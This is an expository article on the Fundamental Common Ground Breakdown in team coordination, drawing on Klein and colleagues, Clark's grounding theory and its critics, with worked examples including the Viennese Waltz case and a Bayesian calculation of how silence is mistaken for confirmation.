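# The Fundamental Common Ground Breakdown in Joint Activity

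## Joint activity, common ground and the Basic Compact

The Fundamental Common Ground Breakdown is a pattern of failure in work that people do together. One partner wrongly believes that another knows something. The other doesn't realize he is missing it, so he never asks, and the first takes his silence as proof that he knows. *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (2004) described and named the pattern. Gary Klein, Paul Feltovich, Jeffrey Bradshaw and David Woods, who wrote the paper, study human teams and the software that works alongside them. They draw their examples from a flight simulator, air traffic control and their own working lives. Their account of the breakdown rests on their account of how teamwork succeeds.

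Their chapter begins with a case in an operating theatre. A senior resident anaesthesiologist, a doctor still in specialist training, is looking after a patient whose surgeons are preparing to clip a cerebral aneurysm, a weak, bulging spot in a brain artery, but have not yet exposed it. The attending anaesthesiologist, who supervises the resident, leaves during this slow period to check on another patient. Then the first patient's heart rate falls. The resident notices, treats it and pages his supervisor, but the treatment overshoots, and when the attending returns the heart is beating too fast. He looks at the monitors and says, "Nice and tachycardic." The resident answers, "Yeah, well, better than nice and bradycardic."

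Tachycardic means that the heart is beating too fast, and bradycardic means that it is beating too slowly. Someone who knew only these definitions would still miss most of the exchange. The attending was describing the patient's state as he understood it and inviting an explanation. The resident's reply corrected him. The heart had been too slow, and in this operation a slow heart is more dangerous than a fast one. Neither man said which patient he meant, why a slow heart was more dangerous, or that the resident's treatment had caused the fast one. After this correction, they could start working out why the heart had slowed.

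Compressed speech works only if each speaker is right about what the other can fill in. For example, a relay runner has no breath to explain that he is close, that he is reaching out with the baton, and that the teammate ahead should put a hand back to take it. He calls out "stick" and relies on the teammate to understand the rest.

### Joint activity

Klein and colleagues took the idea of joint activity from the Stanford psychologist Herbert Clark, and much of their vocabulary from his book on conversation, *Using Language* (1996). A joint activity is an extended set of behaviours by a group of people who coordinate with one another. It may last a minute, as when a customer pays a cashier, or years, as when two researchers write a paper. Klein and colleagues set two criteria for it. The parties must intend to work together on something that none of them would produce alone, and their work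 must be interdependent, so that what each does depends significantly on what the others do.

Joint activity requires interdependence, which excludes much that looks like teamwork. Two musicians who play the same piece in different rooms are not performing a duet. Two authors who each write half a paper and staple the halves together have worked in parallel, and so have army units that start related missions on a shared timetable and have no further contact.

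Joint activity does not require a shared goal. In 2001, Klein defined coordination as an attempt to reach a common goal by carrying out a script that everyone understands. That definition fits a relay team but not motorists on a busy road, who coordinate at high speed with strangers despite having no common goal beyond staying unhurt and no script beyond the rules and habits of driving. The chapter's broader account covers them. Even two people in a furious argument are engaged in a joint activity as long as both want the argument to continue.

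### Common ground

Common ground is the mutual knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that partners rely on to act together. Klein and colleagues follow Clark in dividing it into three parts.

- *Initial common ground* is what the partners bring with them: general knowledge of the world, the conventions of the task (how this hospital does this operation) and what they already know of each other's training, habits and ways of working.
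- *Public events so far* are the history of the activity up to now. They include the options already gone, since a surgeon cannot uncut tissue, and the precedents the partners have set along the way, such as who takes the lead.
- *The current state of the activity* is the scene in front of the partners, which often works as a record of what they have done. The pieces on a chessboard are the simplest case.

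The two anaesthesiologists had plenty of the first kind of common ground, and the monitors gave them the third. The attending had been out of the room when the heart slowed, so he lacked part of the history until the resident filled him in with one line.

According to Klein and colleagues' review of different teams, the most important knowledge is about the partners themselves: each one's role, skills and goals, the routines the team can carry out, and each participant's "stance", which includes fatigue, time pressure and competing priorities. Partners don't need to know the same things or think alike, and a surgeon and an anaesthesiologist should not. People with different training may have to work harder to understand each other, but Klein and colleagues think this work may improve the result because it makes people reconcile views they would otherwise have left unexamined.

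This is why they insist that common ground is a process, not a state of having identical knowledge. Partners communicate, test, update, tailor and repair their understanding of one another. Teams prepare before they start, add reminders as they work, tell one another about changes the others could not see, and watch for signs that someone's understanding has diverged. The terminology is slightly inconsistent, since the same chapter also defines common ground as a body of mutual knowledge. The two descriptions are compatible if that knowledge lasts only while somebody maintains it.

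The word "mutual" carries more weight than it seems to. Two people can believe the same thing without its being common ground between them, and Clark, who adapts an analysis by the philosopher David Lewis, gives a definition that shows why. A proposition *p* is common ground for a group if there is some basis *b*, typically a situation they are all in, such that:

1. everyone in the group is aware of *b*;
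2. *b* makes it plain to each of them that the others are aware of it too;
3. *b* makes it plain to them that *p*.

Clark gives the example of a father and son looking together at a conch shell on a beach. The scene, in which each notices that the other is looking, is the shared basis that makes it common ground that there is a shell between them. He contrasts this with a case in which each believes it is mutually settled that the father will be home at six. The father believes this because of a note that the son never read, and the son believes it because of a note that the father never got. They agree, but they have no shared basis, and neither is justified in counting on the other.

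Only an omniscient observer could state what is common ground between two people. The people themselves act on their individual beliefs about it, which can be wrong without either person noticing. Clark's shell example shows this breakdown with nothing at stake. The father takes it as mutually understood that the shell is a snail shell, while the son takes it as mutually understood that it is a conch. The mistake comes out only later, when the father asks what his son thought of the snail shell and the son replies, "What snail shell?"

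### Grounding

People usually work to establish that a partner has understood what they said, so that it becomes part of the common ground. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, call this grounding. They start with a recorded conversation in which a man they call Alan asks a woman they call Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She says, "have a car?" and answers no only after he says, "yeah."

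Clark and Brennan hold that Alan *presented* his question when he finished the sentence, but succeeded in asking it only once Barbara *accepted* it by giving evidence that she thought she understood. They list four states a listener may be in at the end of a presentation: she did not notice that anyone spoke, she noticed but did not hear the words correctly, she heard the words but did not grasp what the speaker meant, or she understood. Barbara apparently thought she had understood the first part of Alan's sentence but had heard the end without understanding it, so she queried the end.

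Understanding is never perfect, and partners cannot keep checking until it is. Under Clark and Brennan's *grounding criterion*, they try to reach a mutual belief that they have understood each other "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". The same two people will therefore check a great deal in one conversation and hardly at all in another. Klein and colleagues contrast friends who are chatting, for whom a nod is enough, with parties to a contract, who will test each other's reading of it at length. The criterion is a sensible way to save effort, but it also means that partners routinely stop checking before they are certain, based on their own estimate of how much certainty the occasion needs.

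Clark and Brennan argue that in ordinary talk people look for positive signs that they have been understood. They say that people who only watched for signs of trouble, and assumed all was well if none appeared, would accept much that they had little reason to accept. Three common positive signs they describe are an acknowledgement such as "uh huh", a next remark that fits the last one (such as an answer to a question), and unbroken attention. Some of these take almost no effort across a table but are hard to get in a letter.

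The model comes from research on conversation, and it applies less well to other activities than its popularity suggests. Koschmann and LeBaron (2003) ran into difficulties when they tried to use it to analyse a recorded fragment of abdominal surgery performed with an endoscopic camera. Klein and colleagues warn that conversation is a partial guide to teamwork, because it leaves out plans, leaders and the split-second timing that a relay team trains for. They borrow a fairly modest idea from the model, that partners need evidence that they understand each other and settle for a limited amount of it.

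### The Basic Compact

Grounding takes effort, and the effort is often for somebody else's benefit. Klein and colleagues propose that joint activity rests on a *Basic Compact*, an agreement, usually tacit, to take part and to do the work that coordination requires. Partners to the compact undertake to:

- relax some of their own short-term goals where the joint work needs it;
- try to detect and correct any loss of common ground that might disrupt the activity;
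- acknowledge signals, give the sender some idea of what they took a signal to mean, and show that they are getting ready to act on it;
- keep their own actions reasonably predictable;
- tell the others if they intend to drop out.

The chapter illustrates the compact with a two-car convoy, an example adapted from the computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque. Bob wants to drive home from a party but does not know the way. Alice does, and she is going somewhere near his house, so he can follow her. If she does not know he is behind her, she may slip through a gap in the traffic or run a light and lose him. Once she agrees to lead, she has to drive more slowly and attentively, stay behind slow traffic instead of working around it, and pass up a shorter route that is harder to follow. This takes more effort and gets her home no sooner. Klein and colleagues add that the two need to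 settle the arrangement directly, since a go-between would leave each unsure what the other had agreed to.

Partners renew the compact or let it weaken as the work goes on, and its strength varies. Peacekeeping missions, whose members differ in culture and may be far apart, can struggle to maintain it, and some teams deliberately simplify their plans because they know they cannot coordinate complex ones. The compact also depends on each partner being reasonably confident that the others will do their share, including speaking up when something has gone wrong.

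### The joint action ladder

A partner who sends a message needs to know whether the recipient has attended to it, perceived its content, understood it, and acted on it. Klein and colleagues take these four steps from Clark's *joint action ladder*. The first three correspond closely to the states Clark and Brennan describe for a listener, and the ladder adds action.

In the chapter's example, F and K are writing a paper together by e-mail. F writes that their messages have left him confused and that they ought to talk. The note can fail at any stage. A virus may have disabled K's mail, so that he never sees that it has arrived. He may see it among hundreds of others, open it to find out whether it concerns the paper, and never read the detail. He may read every word and misunderstand. If he does understand, he still has to act on it. Part of what he has to do is tell F how far he got, even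 if he can only say that the message came and the attachment would not open.

K replies that he has been feeling the same way and is free the next afternoon. The reply shows that the e-mail arrived and that K read it, so F does not need to ask, and it suggests that K understood. Clark calls this the principle of *downward evidence*. Success on a higher rung is evidence of success on the rungs below, so a colleague who does what a message asked has very probably read it.

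Sending a message does not show that anybody read it, and receiving it does not show that the recipient understood it. Klein and colleagues call inferences down the ladder "usually benign" and inferences up it very risky. Inferences down the ladder can still be wrong, since a person may do the right thing for reasons unrelated to the message. They concede that people make the risky inference all the time, because a team that stopped to confirm every message would get nothing done. They say the breakdown occurs when people wrongly assume that a partner has climbed the ladder.

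### Where the term comes from

The idea comes from Clark's work on conversation and from a study that Klein, Armstrong, Woods, Gokulachandra and Klein carried out in 2000 on distributed replanning, in which people in different places have to change a plan under way. In the incidents they examined, common ground was continually eroding and needing repair. Klein and colleagues later listed six typical reasons why teams lose it. The last is that people fail to monitor whether messages have been confirmed and become confused over who knows what. They judged this confusion common enough to name and examine more closely, though they give no figure for how often it occurs. Their chapter, whose manuscript is dated 7 June 2004, appeared in *Organizational Simulation* (Rouse and Boff, 2005).

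## The four steps of the breakdown

The breakdown involves two people, whom Klein and colleagues call Party A and Party B, and a piece of knowledge that one of them lacks. If X stands for that knowledge, the steps are:

1. A believes that B knows X.
2. B does not know X, and does not know that he is supposed to know it.
3. B therefore does not ask for X.
4. A takes the absence of a request as confirmation that B knows X.

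Neither of them then notices that they hold different beliefs about what B knows and what he is supposed to know.

A can be entirely right about X, since his mistake is about what B knows. B's ignorance of X is not enough to cause the breakdown, because people usually ask for what they know they need. B must also not realize that he needs X. He may have no idea that X exists, or he may know that he lacks it but not that anyone is counting on him to know it. For example, a new shop assistant may never have learned the code for the burglar alarm. This doesn't worry her, because she thinks the manager locks up. The manager thinks that she locks up and has the code. She has no reason to ask for it, so he doesn't find out that she lacks it.

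### The Viennese Waltz

Klein and colleagues illustrate the steps with an episode they call the Viennese Waltz. Gary gave a talk on decision making at a conference in Scotland, and someone in the audience asked him to give it again in Vienna a few months later. He had another engagement, so he arranged for his colleague Dave to go instead. Dave was willing but had no time to prepare a talk, so Gary told him he could give the Scotland presentation as it stood. Gary then asked Veronica, his production associate, to give Dave the presentation, and she sent him a file.

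The day before Dave was due to leave, Gary stopped in and found him under pressure because he still had materials to pull together. Surprised, Gary checked that Dave had the presentation from Veronica. Dave had it, but said there were still big gaps to fill. They went through the file slide by slide until Gary asked where the exercise materials were. Dave hadn't known there were any and had been trying to produce them himself. Gary went back to Veronica, and they discovered that she had sent the slides without a separate text file containing the exercise handouts. Gary had used "presentation" to mean everything he had used in Scotland, but Veronica took it to mean the slide file.

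Klein and colleagues do not list what each person believed at each moment, but the story implies roughly this:

| Moment | Gary believes | Veronica believes | Dave believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gary makes his request | Veronica knows that he wants Dave to have everything | Gary wants Dave to have the slides | A finished talk is on its way |
| Veronica sends the file | Dave has all he needs | She has done what Gary asked | The slides are all there is, and he must supply the rest |
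| Gary stops in | Dave has all he needs, so his workload makes no sense | She has done what Gary asked | He must still supply the rest |
| They reach the end of the slides | The exercise never reached Dave | She has done what Gary asked, until Gary comes to see her | Gary already has an exercise |

Gary is Party A throughout, but two people fit the description of Party B. Veronica did not know that the request included the exercise. She thought she fully understood the request, so she had nothing to ask about. Dave, by contrast, knew that the talk had gaps and was working to fill them, but he did not know that Gary had already filled them with a finished exercise. The case therefore contains two breakdowns, and Gary's mistake about Veronica caused his mistake about Dave.

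On the joint action ladder, Veronica attended to Gary's request and perceived its words but did not understand it, so her action was not the one Gary expected. Klein and colleagues attribute this to Gary's carelessness in making the request. When Gary learned that Dave had received a file, he made a risky inference up the ladder and concluded that Veronica had understood what to send.

Gary also reasoned from the fact that Veronica had acted. Action is the top rung, and Klein and colleagues call the inference from action down to understanding usually benign. It failed here because Gary never saw the action itself. He knew only that she had sent "the presentation", which fitted both what he wanted and what she did. If he had seen her message with its single file, the same inference would have exposed the mistake.

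### What Dave's answer does to the definition

In the four steps, A is reassured because B never makes a request. Silence reassured Gary between his request to Veronica and his visit to Dave. But when Dave's workload made Gary suspicious, he asked directly and was truthfully told that the presentation had arrived. Klein and colleagues say this confirmation reinforced Gary's belief that Veronica had understood him. So in their example of the breakdown, both silence and a positive report misled A.

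It is better to widen the last step, so that A takes B's ordinary behaviour, whether silence or a sincere "yes", as confirmation that B knows X. The strict definition does fit this case, since Veronica's silence satisfied all four steps before Dave said anything, but it leaves his answer as an extra misfortune. The two kinds of evidence belong together because they have the same cause. Dave did not ask for the exercise, and said he had the presentation, because as far as he knew Veronica had sent him everything. Another of the chapter's cases, in which a pilot answers "No" when his captain asks whether he is having trouble, follows the same pattern.

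The wider version makes unawareness the essential part of the definition. If Dave had known about the exercise, lost it, and said "yes" to hide the fact, Gary would have held the same false belief for a different reason. The wider version also corrects the word "confirmation", which is slightly too strong. Gary may never have reasoned that Veronica must have understood because she asked no questions. It's at least as likely that nothing made him think about it. The strength of silence or a "yes" as evidence depends on how likely B would be to give the same signal if he did not know.

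### Failures that resemble the breakdown

Klein and colleagues insist that the breakdown is more than a lack of shared understanding. Some invented cases show the difference. In the first, which has all four steps, Ana manages the dining room of a restaurant and Ben cooks. A guest at table six cannot eat nuts. Ana has written this on the booking sheet and believes that Ben has read it, but he is working from an earlier printout without the note. He asks nothing, and Ana takes this as a sign that he knows.

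Now suppose that Ana mentions at the evening briefing that the guest at table six has "the usual problem". Ben, who is in his first week, doesn't know what that is and is too embarrassed to ask in front of the others. As before, Ana sees a cook with no questions and draws the same false conclusion. But this is not the breakdown, because Ben knows that he is missing something. He can end the misunderstanding whenever he finds the courage to ask, and Ana can help by taking him aside and inviting questions. That invitation wouldn't help a cook with an old printout, who doesn't know there is anything to ask. Unlike that cook, who has detected nothing, the embarrassed Ben is also neglecting his side of the Basic Compact, which commits him to repairing lost common ground when he detects it.

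If Ana knows that Ben hasn't heard about the allergy, means to tell him and forgets during a busy hour, she has made an ordinary omission, because she never thought that he knew. A note reading "tell Ben" would solve the problem. In the breakdown, she would read the note and think that she had already told him.

Two people can also share a false belief. Ana and Ben both think the guest with the allergy is at table six, but she has swapped places with a friend at table nine. Each is right about what the other believes, so they have no misunderstanding of each other to discover. This can be as dangerous as the breakdown, and checking with each other makes it worse because each will confirm the other's mistake. They need to check where the guest is actually sitting.

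Open disagreement is easier to distinguish from the breakdown. Ben knows about the allergy but thinks a little almond oil in the dressing can't matter, and he says so. Ana disagrees. They may argue furiously, but neither is mistaken about what the other thinks.

The last case does qualify. Ana and Ben go through the bookings together at five o'clock and miss nothing. At eight, a guest at table two, close to the open kitchen, tells Ana that she can't eat nuts either. Ana assumes Ben overheard, but he was standing under a noisy extractor fan. He doesn't know there is anything to ask, so Ana gets no question that would reveal her mistake. Nobody worded a message badly or failed to read one, and the pair had a good understanding three hours earlier. The chapter's rerouted flight is a similar case, since its captain knew about a storm and assumed a controller knew too.

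The ladder also fits this case somewhat awkwardly, because Ana sent Ben no message. The guest's remark could count as a signal that Ben failed to attend to, but nobody addressed it to him. The four steps cover situations like this, in which A merely assumes that B has witnessed something, more naturally than the ladder does.

In Clark's example, the father and son whose notes crossed fall outside the definition for another reason. The father is right that his son expects him at six, but only by luck, since the son never read his father's note.

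### The breakdown in a taxonomy of misunderstanding

The most recent attempt to classify failures of this kind, Abbaschian's (2026) *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, does not place the breakdown at a single point in communication. Abbaschian draws on nine fields of research, from communication engineering to intercultural studies, to identify eleven mechanisms, and assigns each to one of eight points in the communication process. Eight of the mechanisms mainly generate a divergence between what a speaker meant and what a listener understood, two mainly amplify an existing divergence, and one mainly governs whether anybody detects and repairs it.

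The obvious counterpart to the breakdown is *Common-Ground Overestimation*, in which one or both participants proceed as though they shared some knowledge or assumption when they don't. Abbaschian places it early in the process, when each participant estimates what the other knows, and treats it as the source of a divergence. Failing to catch the divergence is a separate mechanism, *Repair Failure*, at the very end. The breakdown therefore involves both mechanisms, with A's false belief about B falling under Common-Ground Overestimation and the question B never asks falling under Repair Failure.

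The split is useful in practice because, as Abbaschian points out, better wording reduces the number of divergences while better checking catches more of those that occur, and the effect of one should not be credited to the other. But it also separates trouble from repair, which are connected in the breakdown. Following the conversation analyst Emanuel Schegloff, Abbaschian treats the organisation of repair as largely independent of the kind of trouble that needs repairing. In the breakdown the kind of trouble matters a great deal, because B's unawareness both creates the gap and keeps B from asking the question that would close it.

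Common-Ground Overestimation is also the wider category, because it applies whether or not B realises what he is missing. Ana overestimates the common ground both when Ben is embarrassed and when he has an old printout.

One of Abbaschian's nine worked cases fits the four steps well. A clinician handing over a patient mentions "some abdominal discomfort". She has in mind moderate pain and a low red blood cell count, which suggest internal bleeding. Her colleague takes her to mean normal discomfort after an operation. She assumes that he shares the clinical picture, so she doesn't mention the possible bleeding. Neither checks that they understand each other. Abbaschian names Common-Ground Overestimation as the primary mechanism, meaning the one whose removal would most directly have prevented the misunderstanding. The vagueness of "some" and the missing check are contributing mechanisms. The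 case is stylised and based on documented handover failures.

The Viennese Waltz is not among the nine, and the same coding rules give it a different result. For *Encoding Ambiguity*, a coder asks whether a competent listener could have read the same words in another valid way, and whether this listener did. Veronica did so with "presentation". A coder could also make a case for *Referential Misalignment*, in which two people connect one expression to different things. Abbaschian gives a missing attachment as an example of distortion by the medium, but only when the medium itself altered what arrived, and here Veronica left the file out. So Klein and colleagues' own example would probably be coded under another heading, with Common-Ground Overestimation only as a contributing factor.

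Both schemes could be right. Abbaschian classifies the causes of misunderstandings, while the four steps describe a condition that two people get into, and an ambiguous word is one of several things that can lead to it.

The two schemes also differ in what they cover. For Abbaschian, a misunderstanding exists when a listener takes a message to mean something other than what the speaker meant. This definition excludes disagreement, as the four steps do. It also excludes the case of the guest at table two for as long as Ana says nothing to Ben about her, because there is no message whose meaning Ben could reconstruct. A misunderstanding in this sense begins only when Ana says something that relies on the allergy, such as "the same for table two", and the breakdown may have begun an hour earlier.

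Abbaschian rates the support for Common-Ground Overestimation as high, based on how many separate bodies of research back the mechanism, not how often it occurs. The taxonomy is untested. Abbaschian alone coded all nine cases, six of them constructed or stylised, and presents them as illustrations rather than validation.

### Whether there is any common ground to lose

The idea of a breakdown in common ground assumes that the partners had some. Several researchers deny this, partly on evidence from surgery. In *Dissecting Common Ground*, Koschmann, LeBaron and colleagues (2001) examined how people in the operating room of a teaching hospital repaired a reference that had gone wrong, during an endoscopic operation in which someone was learning to recognise the structures on view. At this stage the researchers found the vocabulary of Clark and Catherine Marshall useful and asked only for more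 theory. Paul Feltovich co-wrote both this study and the Klein chapter, which cited it three years later as a warning that people looking at the same scene can wrongly think they see the same thing and interpret it alike.

Timothy Koschmann and Curtis LeBaron soon went further. Because they had difficulty applying Clark's model to a recorded abdominal operation, they called common ground "a confusing metaphor rather than a useful explanatory mechanism" in *Reconsidering Common Ground* (2003) and urged researchers to describe joint activity without it. Nova, Sangin and Dillenbourg summarise their reasoning, before disputing it, in *Reconsidering Clark's Theory in CSCW* (computer-supported cooperative work). According to this reasoning, common ground cannot count as an empirical fact because nobody can observe it directly or indirectly. And if it is something that speakers possess, a kind of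 mental storeroom for what they have agreed, then it is "a place without place". The storeroom picture has some basis in the original texts, since Clark and Brennan describe common ground as a "vast amount of shared information".

The critics have suggested what to study instead. In *Can You See the Cystic Artery Yet?*, Koschmann, LeBaron and colleagues (2011) traced every reference to one artery through an operation and asked how the participants' understanding of it was "talked and worked into being" as they followed the surgical procedure. On this approach, surgeon and trainee arrive at the artery together by operating and talking, rather than each holding it in memory as an item they could compare.

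In *The Trouble with Common Ground*, Koschmann (2016) argues that Clark's model does not adequately explain how meaning emerges for each person from turn to turn. He prefers to start from the sociologist Alfred Schütz's idea of "motive coordination", in which one person's purpose in acting becomes the other's reason for responding. In *The illusion of common ground*, Cowley and Harvey (2016) reject the technical notion altogether. In their view, it pictures isolated individuals reasoning about stored information, and so leaves out the bodily activity, experience and patterns of speech through which people do things together.

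Nova and colleagues reply that the critics targeted an early version of Clark's theory that was overly mental. In his 1996 book, common ground consists of *coordination devices*, which are whatever leads partners to expect the same next move from each other. Conventions and precedents are partly in people's heads, but an observer can record an explicit agreement or a conspicuous feature of the scene. Nova and colleagues also argue, citing the Klein chapter, that common ground is a process of building and maintaining mutual understanding, not a place.

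The reply is a better answer to the complaint that common ground can't be observed than to the complaint that it doesn't exist. A researcher can film two people agreeing on something but can't tell from the film whether they understood the agreement the same way, which is the question that matters in the breakdown. The appeal to process is also hard to reconcile with talk of losing common ground, because a process can stop or go badly but can't be lost.

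A simpler reply drops the shared store and keeps the beliefs. Each partner has his own version of the common ground, which is what he believes the two of them hold in common. He uses that version both to choose his words and to interpret his partner's, and there is no combined version. Clark comes close to this when he allows that people act only on their individual beliefs about what is common. Abbaschian builds something similar into a formal model of communication, in which the speaker's working picture of the listener and the listener's own state are separate quantities that need not match. A mismatch does no harm until it affects how someone words or interprets a message.

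On this reading, partners lose common ground when their versions of it start to differ and neither of them notices. At eight o'clock in the restaurant, Ana's version gained an item that Ben's did not, though they lost nothing they already shared.

The four steps stay the same on this reading because none of them refers to common ground. They describe what A believes about B, what B lacks, and what B does. Someone persuaded by Koschmann and LeBaron can therefore accept the four steps without calling the pattern a common ground breakdown.

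Cowley and Harvey pose a greater difficulty because they distrust appeals to inner representations in general, and a belief about what a colleague knows is one. One could still describe the Viennese Waltz purely as behaviour, by saying that Gary acted as though Dave had the exercise and Dave acted as though nobody did. This description is enough to recognise the breakdown, but it doesn't explain why Gary saw no need to send Dave anything more.

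### Whether the pattern shows only in hindsight

Neither party can report the breakdown while it lasts. A person who said "I wrongly believe that you know this" would have stopped believing it, and a person who could name what he was unaware of would no longer be unaware of it. An outsider who can see both sides could identify the breakdown sooner. A waiter who had read both Ana's booking sheet and Ben's printout, for example, could do so at seven o'clock, before Ben had cooked anything. Researchers who create the gap themselves know about it in advance. So the definition does not depend on hindsight, although the people involved usually need hindsight to recognize the breakdown.

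Abbaschian's model makes a similar separation in symbols. *M* is the meaning the speaker intends, and *M̂* is the meaning the listener reconstructs. A misunderstanding exists when *d*(*M*, *M̂*) ≥ *τ*, where *d* measures the distance between the two meanings and *τ* is the smallest difference that would change what the listener does or concludes. Detection occurs when *q*, the probability that a misunderstanding exists given everything observable in the interaction so far, reaches a level *γ*. A misunderstanding is undetected when *d* has reached *τ* but *q* is still below *γ*. In the breakdown, B's unawareness keeps *q* low because he says and does little that would raise it. Abbaschian has not estimated any of these quantities from data.

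Most cases are found in hindsight. Abbaschian notes that researchers can usually identify a misunderstanding only because someone later corrects or questions it, so the evidence over-represents the ones people caught. To find one that never surfaced, an investigator needs a record of the exchange and independent evidence of what the speaker meant. Cases collected after a surprise or an accident can't show how common the breakdown is, because they leave out the times when the gap closed by chance or did no harm.

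Hindsight can also make a case look more like the breakdown than it was. Someone who was too embarrassed to ask has a good reason to say afterwards that he didn't know there was anything to ask about, and someone who forgot to pass on a message may remember assuming that everyone knew. The Viennese Waltz presumably comes from Party A himself, since Gary and Dave share their first names with two of the chapter's authors, Gary Klein and David Woods. But the evidence that Dave was unaware doesn't depend on anyone's memory of his thoughts. He was making materials for the talk the day before his trip, which he would hardly have done if he had known that Gary had them ready. There is less evidence of how Veronica understood the request, mainly the one file she sent and her own explanation afterwards.

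Nova and colleagues used a method that comes closer to capturing such beliefs as people held them at the time. Ten teams of three students hunted for a virtual object on a university campus, using tablet computers that showed a map and let them send one another notes. Afterwards the players watched a replay of their movements and messages. At selected moments the experimenter asked one player whether he knew what a particular teammate had been doing, then asked the teammate whether the answer was right. This compares A's belief about B with B's own account, and can reveal a mismatch even in a game where nothing went wrong. Both answers still rely on memory, and the players gave them knowing how the game had ended.

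## Why silence is taken as confirmation

In the last step of the breakdown, A treats a question that never came as evidence. He may not put his reasoning into words, but his confidence is justified only if an argument like this one is sound:

1. If B lacked X, he would ask for it.
2. B has not asked for it.
3. Therefore B has X.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and A is usually right that B hasn't asked. But the *asking premise*, that B would ask for X if he lacked it, is incomplete, because B will ask only if he knows he is supposed to have X. With that condition added, the premise is true of most conscientious colleagues, but A can then conclude only that B either has X or doesn't know he is supposed to have it. Klein and colleagues rely on this qualified premise when they remark that Veronica, in the Viennese Waltz, would have asked Gary about the text file if she had been unsure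 whether to send it, but she didn't ask because she wasn't unsure.

A can easily miss the condition if he tests the premise on himself. Klein and colleagues describe the common shortcut of assuming that other people see events as we do and will react as we would. They think it is reasonable in many settings but weaker than imagining events from the other person's position. Gary could picture himself without the exercise handouts and feel sure that he would notice, but he would be picturing someone who still knew there were handouts.

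### What a person must know in order to ask

Philosophers have argued that not knowing the answer to a question isn't enough to make the question appropriate. Willard-Kyle argues in *The Knowledge Norm for Inquiry* that a person should wonder about a question only if he knows that it has a true answer. It would be odd, for example, for a detective to investigate who committed a murder without enough evidence to know that there had been one. Willard-Kyle traces the idea to a puzzle in Plato, who wrote that nobody can inquire into what he doesn't know, since "he doesn't even know what he'll inquire into".

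Willard-Kyle proposes a standard for good inquiry rather than a prediction about behaviour, but the standard helps to explain Dave's silence. He could not sensibly have asked where the exercise was, because he did not know there was one. He could have asked, "Is there anything else I should have?", which has a true answer whether or not there was an exercise, but nothing prompted him to.

Willard-Kyle also points out that people routinely infer from a question that the person asking doesn't know the answer. This is usually a good inference, and it may make A's inference look better than it is. But it doesn't follow that people who don't ask know the answer.

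Miyake and Norman (1978), in *To Ask a Question, One Must Know Enough*, tested how the number of questions people ask depends on what they already know. They had noticed beginners asking few questions at a seminar on computer techniques meant for them, while more expert programmers dominated the discussion. They predicted that learners would ask the most questions when the material suited their knowledge, because experts reading a beginner's text already know the material and beginners reading an expert's text know too little to form questions.

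Miyake and Norman recruited sixty undergraduates who knew little or nothing about computers or text editors, and taught half of them three commands of one editor. All sixty then read a manual for a different editor, one or two sentences at a time, and spoke their questions and thoughts aloud. Half of each group had an easy manual in non-technical language, and half had a hard one written for experienced readers. The experimenter never answered questions about the manual. Since some people talk more than others, the researchers adjusted each student's question count for how many they had asked while learning an unfamiliar board game.

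With the easy manual, the untrained students asked about more concepts than the trained ones, with adjusted averages of 2.1 and 0.8. With the hard manual, the untrained students asked about fewer, with averages of 1.1 and 1.8. The untrained students therefore asked about roughly half as many concepts when the text was harder for them.

The result depends partly on the adjustment. In the raw counts, untrained students with the hard manual asked about 12.5 concepts and trained students about 15.3, a small difference given a standard deviation of 7.6 in each group. The untrained students were also far from silent, and they knew they were supposed to understand the manual, whereas B does not know this about X. So the experiment doesn't reproduce the breakdown, but it does undermine the assumption that people ask more questions the more they are missing.

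### Why the inference usually works

People constantly take silence as confirmation, and they are mostly right to. Klein and colleagues attribute this to shared scripts, which lead partners to expect particular actions in particular circumstances. If the routine requires anyone who spots a certain problem to report it, a colleague who hasn't reported it presumably hasn't spotted it. A driver who sees no brake lights ahead concludes that the car in front is not slowing down. Without such inferences, partners would have to keep announcing that nothing had changed.

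In the restaurant, Ana doesn't visit the kitchen every ten minutes to ask whether Ben has enough plates, because he would shout if he ran out. Her inference is sound because a cook can't run out of plates without noticing. But if Ben's printout lacks the note about the nut allergy, he can work from it all evening without noticing, because the page looks complete. Ana hears nothing from him in either case, so relying on his silence saves her trips to the kitchen but also keeps her from finding out that the note is missing.

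In the Viennese Waltz, Dave would have asked where the presentation was if Veronica had forgotten to send anything, so Gary could reasonably have taken Dave's silence as a sign that a file had arrived. But the silence was poor evidence that the file was complete.

Both people must also share the same script. Her version of the routine led the shop assistant to say nothing about the alarm code, whereas the manager's version would have led her to ask about it.

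### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A has handed a job to B and is 90% sure that B has a file he needs for it. A assumes that B would never ask for the file if he had it, and that if he lacked it, he would have a 90% chance of asking at each opportunity, such as a meeting or a phone call. At the first opportunity, B doesn't mention the file.

Bayes' theorem is the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. It compares how likely the evidence would be if B had the file with how likely it would be if he lacked it. On A's assumptions, B is certain to be silent if he has the file and has a 10% chance of being silent if he doesn't, so:

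P(B has the file, given one silence) = (0.9 × 1) / (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.9 / 0.91 ≈ 98.9%

The probability that a person who lacks the file would stay silent three times in a row is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. After three silences, A's confidence is therefore 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.001), or about 99.99%.

Now suppose that 70% of the people who lack the file don't know that they are supposed to have it, and never ask. The other 30% behave as A expects. The chance that someone without the file is silent once is then 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.73, and the chance that he is silent three times is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.001 = 0.7003. The correct calculations are:

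- after one silence, 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.73) ≈ 92.5%
- after three silences, 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7003) ≈ 92.8%

| Silences so far | A's confidence that B has the file | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 98.9% | 92.5% |
| 2 | 99.9% | 92.8% |
| 3 | 99.99% | 92.8% |
| Many more | approaches 100% | 92.8% |

After three silences, A puts the risk that B lacks the file at about 1 in 9,000. The true risk is about 7%, or 650 times as high.

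The correct probability barely changes after the first silence because almost everyone who was going to ask has already asked. Of the people who lack the file and have stayed silent once, 96% don't know they should have it. Waiting longer can't distinguish them from people who have the file, since neither group will ever ask. If *p* is A's initial confidence and *u* is the share of people lacking the file who don't know they should have it, the probability can never rise above *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*u*), which here is 0.9 / 0.97, or about 0.93.

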